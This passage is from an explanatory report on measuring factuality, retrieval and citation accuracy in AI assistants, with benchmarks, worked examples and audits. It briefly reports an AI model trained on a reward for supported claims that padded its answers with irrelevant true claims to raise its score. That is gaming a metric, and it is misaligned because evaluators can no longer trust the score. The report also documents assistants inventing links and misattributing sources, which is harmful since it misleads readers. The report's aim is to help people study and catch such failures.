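$\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over only the questions it answers. The measure assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

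Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy these assumptions fairly well, so the team asked three systems of the time to write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Irrelevant facts counted against a system even if they were true. Based on the published shares, Perplexity would have scored about 85% if irrelevant facts had been excluded.

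Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team automated it. One language model split the text into claims, a search tool retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and another model judged each claim true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version of this automated checker came within two percentage points of the human score. Such a close average can hide many wrong verdicts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Verdicts chosen at random would have put ChatGPT at 50%, only 8.3 points from its true score. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, it was more accurate than a smaller model on individual claims, but its average was often further from the human score because most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. A checker that ranks models correctly may therefore be unreliable for finding the sentences an editor should fix.

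Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. It extended FActScore's method beyond biographies by using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *VeriFact* (2025) notes that SAFE also added a step, missing from FActScore, that makes each claim self-contained. SAFE then discards claims irrelevant to the question. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), SAFE checks each remaining claim with up to five rounds of searches and decides whether the results support it, contradict it or have no bearing on it.

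Later tools changed individual steps. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact extracts claims from larger blocks of text and skips some searches if the model is already confident of the verdict. MiniCheck uses a small model to judge each sentence without splitting it, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025).

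Precision scores from these tools are comparable only if the same splitter, evidence source and judge model produced them. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five training methods meant to make models more accurate. Changing the evidence source or the judge model moved the scores more than any of the methods did. *MedScore* (2025) likewise found that the choice of verification method greatly changed the factuality scores of medical answers.

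### How accurate the checkers are

The main public comparison of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a document, and human annotators have decided whether the document supports it. The leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, so that a checker cannot do well simply by passing everything:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of supported claims passed} + \text{share of unsupported claims caught}}{2}$$

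Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a score of 79.51% for their system, where guessing would give 50%. This was higher than every other average on the leaderboard as of November 15, 2026. The next best was a single model, nimble-v4-max, at 79.45%. That is within GauntletScore's 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two are level. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the total.

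GauntletScore has two models read each claim and brings in a third unless both confidently find support. It accepts a finding of contradiction only if two models agree. It passed 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its models working alone passed more supported claims (89.1%) but caught fewer unsupported ones (66.6%).

These rates cause problems when most claims are true. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and 900 of them have support. A checker with GauntletScore's average rates would catch 77 of the 100 unsupported claims, but it would also flag 163 supported ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would estimate the assistant's claim precision at 76% instead of the actual 90%.

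Results also vary widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. On summaries of CNN articles, GauntletScore had the best result on the leaderboard but caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. It accepted only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, often rejecting the others because of a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions, all the leading systems scored close to 60%.

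LLM-AggreFact supplies the evidence, whereas a reviewer usually has to find it. DeepFact tested this harder task on 621 claims from research reports. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE classified 55.9% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. Such checkers read short extracts from search results and tend to answer "unsupported" when an extract is inconclusive. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds and then searches each one for answers to detailed follow-up questions. Its accuracy was 83.4%, or 87.2% with GPT-5.

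DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage on the benchmark, because experts had revised the labels partly by reviewing its verdicts. But its verdicts also matched the existing labels for 84.6% and 82.0% of claims in two outside datasets, so its accuracy is not limited to that benchmark. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since checking a claim with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

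People also find such claims hard to judge. Specialists working alone were right on 60.8% of hidden test claims in their own fields. About four in five of these claims contained planted errors, so the figure mainly reflects errors they overlooked. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from successively better checkers. An analysis of these decisions found that a correct checker put a mistaken specialist right in 22.4% of cases, while a mistaken checker misled a correct specialist in 2.8%. It seems best to let a checker propose verdicts with evidence and have a person accept or reject them.

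For news, Wilde and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 that can search the web. Its F1 score against expert verdicts, averaged over true and false claims, was 0.69 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a checker's flags that are correct with the share of all errors it catches. This checker too rejected many claims that experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that in 60% of them the checker was right or the claim was open to real doubt. For example, experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Some of the errors attributed to a checker may therefore be mistakes in the expert verdicts.

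### Marking the words at fault

In the bird flu example, only the words "and Europe" are wrong. A tool that identifies those words is more useful to an editor than one that rejects the whole sentence. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) collects 6,461 answers from six existing datasets in which people had marked the exact stretches of text, or spans, that were false or unsupported. The answers cover six tasks: questions with no accompanying text, questions about a supplied passage, descriptions of structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. Summaries make up 56% of the answers.

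Huang and Lane score detectors word by word, again with F1. If a detector marked all five words of "in the UK and Europe" when only two were wrong, it would find every faulty word, but only 40% of the words it marked would be faulty. Its F1 would be 0.57. At sentence level, the same detection would count as a complete success, so sentence scores are usually higher.

| Detector | Method | F1 for words | Range across the six tasks | F1 for sentences |
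|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth model | Trained on errors marked by people | 0.518 | 0.354–0.865 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini | General model with instructions, reasoning switched on | 0.498 | 0.402–0.603 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect | Trained on the same marked errors as the RAGTruth model | 0.482 | 0.198–0.833 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | Trained on text with planted errors | 0.381 | 0.243–0.696 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA | Trained on errors marked by a model | 0.239 | 0.072–0.363 | 0.484 |
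| MiniCheck | Judges whole sentences | None | None | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | Judges whole sentences | None | None | 0.595 |

The RAGTruth model ranked first partly because of the test's composition. The dataset that supplied its training examples also supplied 41% of the benchmark's answers, including all those in two tasks. The model scored 0.835 on summaries from that dataset but 0.357 on a set of older summaries. It was trained on summaries with few errors and marked too little elsewhere. Errors appeared in 96% of PsiloQA's training examples, and it marked too much in answers that were mostly sound. GPT-5-mini's scores varied least between tasks, but its score fell from 0.498 to 0.425 without reasoning. A newsroom choosing a detector should therefore test it on a sample of its own assistant's answers, with a realistic share of errors.

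Huang and Lane also examined what GPT-5-mini missed. It marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked, or 74.9%, though often with quite different boundaries. When its span was too long, it was too long by 23 words on average, and when too short, by 31. They then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans that it missed entirely:

- Labelling errors (64%): the source supports the words, or they are an acceptable paraphrase or a modest inference.
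- Overgeneralisation (14%): the answer stretches the scope, strength or certainty of what the source establishes.
- Unsupported detail (11%): the answer adds something specific, such as calling a restaurant "casual" when the data leave its atmosphere blank.
- Misattribution (7%): the answer assigns information to the wrong source, person or thing.
- Subjective language (3%): the answer adds praise or atmosphere, such as "cozy".

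If this sorting is right, GPT-5-mini truly missed only about 9% of all the marked spans. But nobody checked the sorting by hand, and one OpenAI model may wrongly accept claims that another missed. Reviewers also tend to disagree about where a "modest inference" becomes an "overgeneralisation". The more useful result is that most of the remaining misses were slight departures from the source rather than complete inventions.

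### Where claim-by-claim checking fails

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim per state, but a reviewer could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Each trivially true claim raises the precision. In the library example, a reviewer could split the last claim into "the library lent records", which the archive supports, and "it was the first in the county to do so", for which there is no evidence. Precision would rise from 1/3 to 2/4 although the answer had not changed.

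Fine splitting can also remove the error. Copilot's claim about Musk might become "the public reacted to the alleged salute" and "Musk resigned". Both could pass, because the only unsupported part was the causal link between them. Coarse splitting can reject correct details along with wrong ones. DeepFact checks whole sentences and marks a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is, so the library sentence would fail even though it names the right architect. A checker may also overlook one wrong detail in a long passage. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 news summaries that one of its models got wrong when working alone, in 8 cases because it read the summary sentence by sentence. The evidence for splitting sentences into smaller claims is weaker. Earlier studies that Metropolitansky and Larson cite found that smaller claims did not consistently improve fact-checking. A sensible rule is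 to split wherever two parts could receive different verdicts, but to keep causes and comparisons whole.

Reviewers can mark a true claim as unsupported because they looked in the wrong place. Perplexity wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, and annotators marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page did not mention it, although the page about *Românul* did. Reviewers who record "no evidence found" should therefore also record where they searched. This mistake is especially likely with local and obscure facts, so the library may really have been the first in its county to lend records.

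The evidence itself may be wrong. Wikipedia's text said the film *Kick* had won "various" awards for a debut director, while a table of awards listed only one. Perplexity repeated the text, and a checker that retrieved only that passage would have approved the claim. A cited study may also be outdated, disputed or unrepresentative of the research. If good sources conflict, the reviewer should record the conflict rather than accept the first source that matches the answer.

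An assistant can also raise its claim precision by adding supported but irrelevant claims, without correcting any errors. Amatya and colleagues found that removing claims irrelevant to the question lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the models that gave long answers. One of the training methods they tested rewarded supported claims whether or not they were relevant, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained irrelevant claims.

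Omissions are a more basic problem, because a missing fact never appears on the list of claims. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England, which says that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, that she lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother became king. It omits how she returned to the succession and became queen. If all its claims are true, its precision is still 100%.

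Some measures add a score for recall, the share of the necessary information that an answer contains. Amatya and colleagues use $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer and $K$ is a target number. With a target of 20, a biography of Mary with 12 supported claims scores 0.6. Adding eight supported claims about her clothes would raise the score to 1, even if the biography still didn't explain how she came to the throne. To catch that omission, a reviewer has to list the facts that the question requires, preferably before reading the answer, and then check for each one.

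## Identifying retrieval and citation errors

Checking an answer claim by claim shows a reviewer which statements lack support, but not how they got into the answer. Two cases in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* show why the origin of an error matters. ChatGPT's answer about the pope, described earlier, named Francis although the cited page named Leo XIV. When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot answered that "a vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC News page from 2006.

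Both answers are out of date, but for different reasons. Copilot chose an unsuitable source, an article almost two decades old, whereas ChatGPT found a page with the right answer and still gave the wrong one. Setting both systems to prefer newer pages would probably help Copilot, but it would not help ChatGPT.

### Points of failure, in order

A search can fail at several points between the question and the answer. Readers can see some signs of each failure, but they usually need the system's logs to confirm it.

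| Point of failure | What the reader sees | What only the logs reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No search when the question needed one | Often an answer without links, giving facts that used to be true | Whether the system sent any query |
| Poor query | Pages that share words with the question but concern something else | The words the system searched for |
| Right document missing from the index, or ranked too low | "I found nothing", or a second-hand source | Whether the index holds the document, and its position in the results |
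| Outdated or unsuitable document chosen | A link to an old, satirical or partisan page | Whether the results included a better page |
| Right passage retrieved but ignored or misread | A cited page that contradicts the answer | Whether the passage reached the model |

An answer without links is weak evidence that the assistant did not search. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026 and found no citation in 95.8% of Perplexity's answers, 30.8% of ChatGPT's and 15.6% of Gemini's. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, Perplexity left out citations in only one of 380 answers, and ChatGPT in 55. The answers alone don't show whether Perplexity searched less often for the 651 queries or searched and showed no links.

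A poor query often returns pages that contain the right words but cover a different subject. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Ask Practical Law AI by asking whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The legal issue was negligence, a term a lawyer would supply before searching. The researchers could see that the documents were irrelevant, but they had to infer that the system had skipped this step.

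When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla, Perplexity replied that RTP had no information on the topic, although RTP had published relevant articles. This error has two possible causes, which a user can't tell apart. The search index, the stored collection of pages that a search engine looks through, may have lacked the articles, or the search engine may have ranked them too low to pass on to the model. An engineer can find out which by searching the index for the exact headline of one of the articles.

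Some documents are missing because their publishers have asked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. A blocked news article can still appear in answers if another site carries a copy. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes how ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

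Whether a document is suitable depends on the question, which is why *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticises methods that give each page a single, fixed quality rating. The 2006 bird flu article, for example, could be a good source for a history of vaccine research. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited only the Kremlin and a Russian embassy. Those are good sources for what the Russian government says, but RTBF's reviewer found that the answer left out crucial context, namely that Putin owed his long presidency to two constitutional changes. Gemini's source for one statement about Greenland, a link to a chat with Gemini, is harder to defend.

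A model can have the right document and still misread it. Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, described the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law while citing the decision that overturned it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced.

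A reader can discover such errors by opening the cited page, but that doesn't prove the model misread it, because the system may have cut the page short or filtered out the crucial sentence before the model saw it. The legal tools list the documents they retrieve but not the passages they give to the model, so Magesh and colleagues often could not tell exactly where an error arose. An answer's links are also an incomplete record of the search. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating them as complete, drawing on research that distinguishes the pages a system visits from those it cites.

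### Retrieval recall and precision

With access to the search results, a reviewer can score the search separately from the answer. Retrieval recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and retrieval precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant:

$$\text{retrieval recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents retrieved}}{\text{all relevant documents in the collection}}$$

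$$\text{retrieval precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents retrieved}}{\text{all documents retrieved}}$$

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the invented town library from the earlier examples. The collection holds four relevant documents: the town archive, a newspaper report, the council's accounts and a page of opening hours. The search returns the archive, the opening hours and three pages about libraries in other towns. It has found two of the four relevant documents, so recall is 50%, and two of its five results are relevant, so precision is 40%. Taking more results from the same ranked list could not lower recall, but it would lower precision if the extra pages were irrelevant.

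Recall is hard to calculate on the open web because nobody knows how many relevant pages exist. Testers can instead pick a known page and ask a question that it answers. Recall for that question is then 1 if the system finds the page and 0 if it doesn't.

Both ratios give every relevant document equal weight. If the user wanted to know who designed the library, only the newspaper report would help, because it names Ada Finch. A search that found only that report would be more useful than one that found the other three relevant documents, even though its recall would be 25% rather than 75%.

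### Testing whether the passages suffice

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a test that avoids this problem. Instead of counting documents, a reviewer asks whether the retrieved text, taken together, is enough to answer the question. For a question $Q$ and retrieved text $C$, the definition is:

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

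"Plausible" means that $A'$ is the right sort of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The reviewer does not need to know the correct answer, so the test also works on live questions that nobody has answered yet. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory fails the test.

The test allows a reader to combine facts but not to invent a link between them. If the text states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader cannot tell where Bob was born. If it also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, the reader can conclude that Bob was born there. The text must also resolve ambiguities. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to identify Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes France almost certain.

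Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, then tried to automate the labelling. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched their labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched 80.9% of the time, and this method requires having the answer in advance.

Combined with a check of the answer itself, the test narrows down the cause of an error:

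| Retrieved text | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The system probably worked as intended | The model misused the text, or the text itself was wrong |
| Insufficient | The model guessed or drew on its training | The search failed, and the model should have abstained |

Right and wrong answers are both common, whether or not the retrieved text is sufficient. The 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered some questions wrongly when the text was sufficient, so better search alone would not have fixed those errors. With insufficient text, the strongest models answered correctly 35–62% of the time, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the search found sufficient text. Some of the questions they got right needed only a yes or no, and for others the text supplied the one fact the model lacked.

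Retrieved text also made the models less willing to abstain, even though it was often insufficient to answer the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro but barely changed for GPT-4o, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supporting text may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer.

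Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false, like the brochure in the earlier example that misprints the library's opening year. Copilot's 2006 article might also be judged sufficient if the reviewer overlooked its date. The reviewer should therefore check the retrieved text against better evidence before blaming the model for a wrong answer.

### The substitution test

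A reviewer who can control the system's inputs can test whether a search failure caused an error by supplying the right document and running the question again, keeping the model, its instructions and the question's wording the same. If the answer becomes correct, the search was probably at fault. If it stays wrong, the model has trouble using the document even when it is supplied.

For the bird flu answer, the reviewer would replace the 2006 page with a recent article on vaccine research. For the pope answer, ChatGPT had already found a suitable page, so the reviewer could instead supply only the sentence that names Leo XIV. If ChatGPT then answered correctly, the original error probably occurred because filtering removed that sentence or ChatGPT overlooked it in a longer text. If ChatGPT still named Francis, it was probably giving more weight to what it had learned in training.

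The same question can produce different answers by chance, so the reviewer should run it several times before and after the change and compare how often the answer is right. The model may also be drawing the answer from its training data instead of the document. To rule this out, the reviewer can run the question with no documents or change a detail in the supplied document. If the altered document dates the library to 1981 and the model answers "1981", it is using the document.

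It also matters whether the new document replaces the old results or is added to them. A model may answer correctly when given only the archive but fail when also given pages about other towns' libraries. In that case, the search can cause the error by returning too many irrelevant pages, even if it finds the right document.

Outside reviewers can rarely replace a product's search results. They can paste the document into their question, but a model may rely more on text that the user supplies than on search results. A correct answer then shows that the model can use the document, but it might not have done so after its own search.

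### Five kinds of citation error

Citations need their own checks, because a sound search can still end in a bad citation. The faults fall into five kinds, all of which appear in the Toolkit:

- Missing: Copilot gave no sources for its answer on whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.
- Invented: ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The article does not exist, and the EU has no official policy of that name.
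- Irrelevant: In reply to a question about why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity linked to an article on a Ukrainian band's Eurovision costumes.
- Wrongly attributed: Gemini credited several statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.
- Real but not supporting the claim: Perplexity wrote that the German news site Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The cited page contained no such description.

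It makes sense to check for these faults in order of effort, starting with the easiest. A program can test whether a link opens. A reviewer can usually tell at a glance whether the page is on the right subject and comes from the publisher named in the answer. Deciding whether the page supports the claim takes the full procedure for checking a claim against a text.

Missing citations can make it harder to spot the claims that most need checking. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated points from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the system adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. If so, the outdated claim stays in the answer without the citation that would have warned a lawyer.

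A dead link in an AI assistant's answer may be invented, or it may point to a page that has since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguished the two by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page once existed. Across ten models and research agents, all older than today's, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% were counted as invented.

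For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. For OpenAI's research agent, about two-thirds of the dead links were to pages that had once existed, so its developers would gain more from a fresher search index than from preventing invented links. Rao and colleagues count a real page that nobody archived as invented, which pushes up their figures for invented links, so their description of these figures as lower bounds is doubtful.

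Checking links automatically is fairly easy. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a link-checking tool, the share of dead links in its answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, a working link does not ensure that the page supports the claim.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures of how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their own citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to:

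$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements about the world}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of citations in the answer, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. This rule avoids penalising an assistant for combining sources.

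Suppose an assistant writes four sentences about the library:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opened in 1974." | Town archive | The year | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Ada Finch designed it, and it cost £90,000." | Newspaper report, council accounts | The architect in the newspaper, the cost in the accounts | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
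| "It has lent records since 1976." | Town archive, page of opening hours | The year in the archive, nothing about records on the other page | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "It closes on Mondays." | None | None | No | None |

The citations fully support three of the four sentences, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 80%. Every sentence may still be true, and the search found every page the answer needed. Both scores are lower because the page of opening hours, which lists the Monday closure, is cited for the wrong sentence. Moving that citation to the last sentence would raise both scores to 100%.

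One missing citation can lower both recall and precision. If the assistant had left out the council accounts, no citation would support the cost of the building. The second sentence would then fail on recall, and the newspaper citation would no longer count toward precision, because it supports only part of a sentence that lacks full support. Both scores would fall to 50%.

Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. If the 2006 article did report a trial in Oxford, Copilot's sentence about it could score perfectly even if it was false. Scores also depend on how a team handles sentences with several sources. Some studies require each page to support the whole sentence by itself. Under that rule, the newspaper and the accounts would both fail, so only two of the five citations would pass and the same answer would score 40% instead of 80%.

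Liu, Zhang and Liang applied their measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023, using 1,450 queries for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Readers tended to find answers with more precise citations less useful. The researchers suggest that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but brought in irrelevant text.

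### Two early tests of finished products

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from news articles whose sources were known. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results, so the articles were not hard to find.

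The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, including some for articles it had identified correctly. Agreements with publishers did not guarantee better results. The owner of the San Francisco Chronicle had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and gave no link for it.

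These figures combine different faults. A tool that names the wrong article has failed to find the document, while one that names the right article but gives a dead link has made a citation error. If a publisher blocks a tool's crawler, the tool's best answer may be that it can't identify the article. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that the task does not reflect typical use and that each tool received each excerpt only once. The test is better evidence of how these tools handled an easy search in early 2025 than of how often their ordinary answers were wrong.

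LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. For the Stanford study of these companies' products, Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in May.

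They first judged whether each answer was correct. They called a correct answer "grounded" if it cited valid sources for its key claims, "misgrounded" if the sources did not support those claims or did not apply, and "ungrounded" if it cited no sources. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%, partly because its longer answers left more room for error. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six and gave incomplete answers to 62%. It searched only Thomson Reuters' own articles on legal practice, so its collection lacked many of the necessary documents. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents to search, but Westlaw's tool and Ask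 Practical Law AI also answered fewer of the questions than it did.

The promise of "hallucination-free" citations was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge, an error that a program that only checks links would miss.

By comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, the researchers also identified likely causes. One answer could have several.

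| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that did not apply, such as one from the wrong jurisdiction or an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning about the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents and misread them. Total error rates alone would not have shown this difference. The test covered the products as they were in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterward.

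### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies have automated most of the checking, so they cover far more citations, but their results depend heavily on the rules they apply, as two audits of Google's AI Overviews illustrate. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 24,060 statements in overviews on medical questions. About a fifth were factual statements without a citation. An automatic checker found support for only 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims on a wider range of topics, and only about 11% lacked sufficient support, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026).

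The two audits covered different topics and also used different rules for judging support. The larger audit accepted claims that a cited page either stated or allowed a reader to infer. It marked a claim as missing from the sources only if none of the cited pages dealt with its substance. The medical audit used a model to estimate the probability that the cited text supported each statement. Part of the gap between the audits' results may therefore reflect how strict the checkers were. People who reviewed 100 verdicts from the larger audit agreed with 98 and found the other two too lenient.

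In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured three of the faults separately in research agents. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models and used a program to extract each cited sentence from the reports and fetch the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right topic | Citations that support the sentence |
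|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the results still show how a quick check can miss unsupported claims. Nearly all the links worked and most led to relevant pages, so a reader who skimmed a few of them would have found little wrong. Only the most laborious check revealed the unsupported claims.

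More searching made citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, which include searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that a model with too many sources mixes up which fact came from which page.

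Their scoring may exaggerate the problem. It requires each cited page to support the whole sentence on its own, which penalises sentences that combine sources, and longer searches may well produce more of those. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may include some the citation was not meant to cover. The decline for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

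*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses complete logs from three open-source multi-agent systems to find where such errors begin. In these systems, searchers extract or summarise material from web pages, researchers write notes from it, and an orchestrator directs the process and assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost at any handover between agents.

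Their method checks each agent only against the material it received. For a given sentence, it asks these questions in turn:

1. Does the agent's input support the sentence? If not, the agent has hallucinated.
2. Does the part of the input that has citations support it? If not, the agent has relied on uncited material.
3. Does the sentence carry any citation? If not, the agent has dropped it.
4. Do the citations it carries cover everything the sentence needs? If not, the agent has dropped some of them.

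If the sentence passes, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the input and repeats the questions until it finds an error or reaches an original web page. On 50 sentences from one system, its results matched those of human reviewers 76% of the time.

On 20 research questions, Nvidia's AI-Q had a citation recall of 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. About 70% of the errors made by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's orchestrator made almost only citation errors, and its reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit's final reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attributed to a page that did not contain it. MS-Agent's developers could recover many citations by repairing the handover between agents, but this would not help TrajectoryKit much.

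In AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, even though the researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. One reason is that many of the researchers' notes never reach the report. The method also favours this result because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first error. If a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled the same fact, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

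The team then ran what was in effect a large substitution test, replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited and leaving the rest of AI-Q unchanged. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The gain in recall is tentative because it is only slightly larger than the standard error of each figure, about four percentage points. Even if the gain is real, about 30% of the statements that needed a citation still lacked full support, so the notes can explain only a small part of the problem.

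## Identifying and measuring overconfidence

A sentence can cite the right page and still claim more than the page supports. In one of the earlier library examples, the building "probably opened in 1974" according to the only surviving record, but the assistant drops "probably". To catch this, a reviewer has to compare how confident the sentence sounds with how much confidence the evidence justifies.

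### Expressed, internal and warranted certainty

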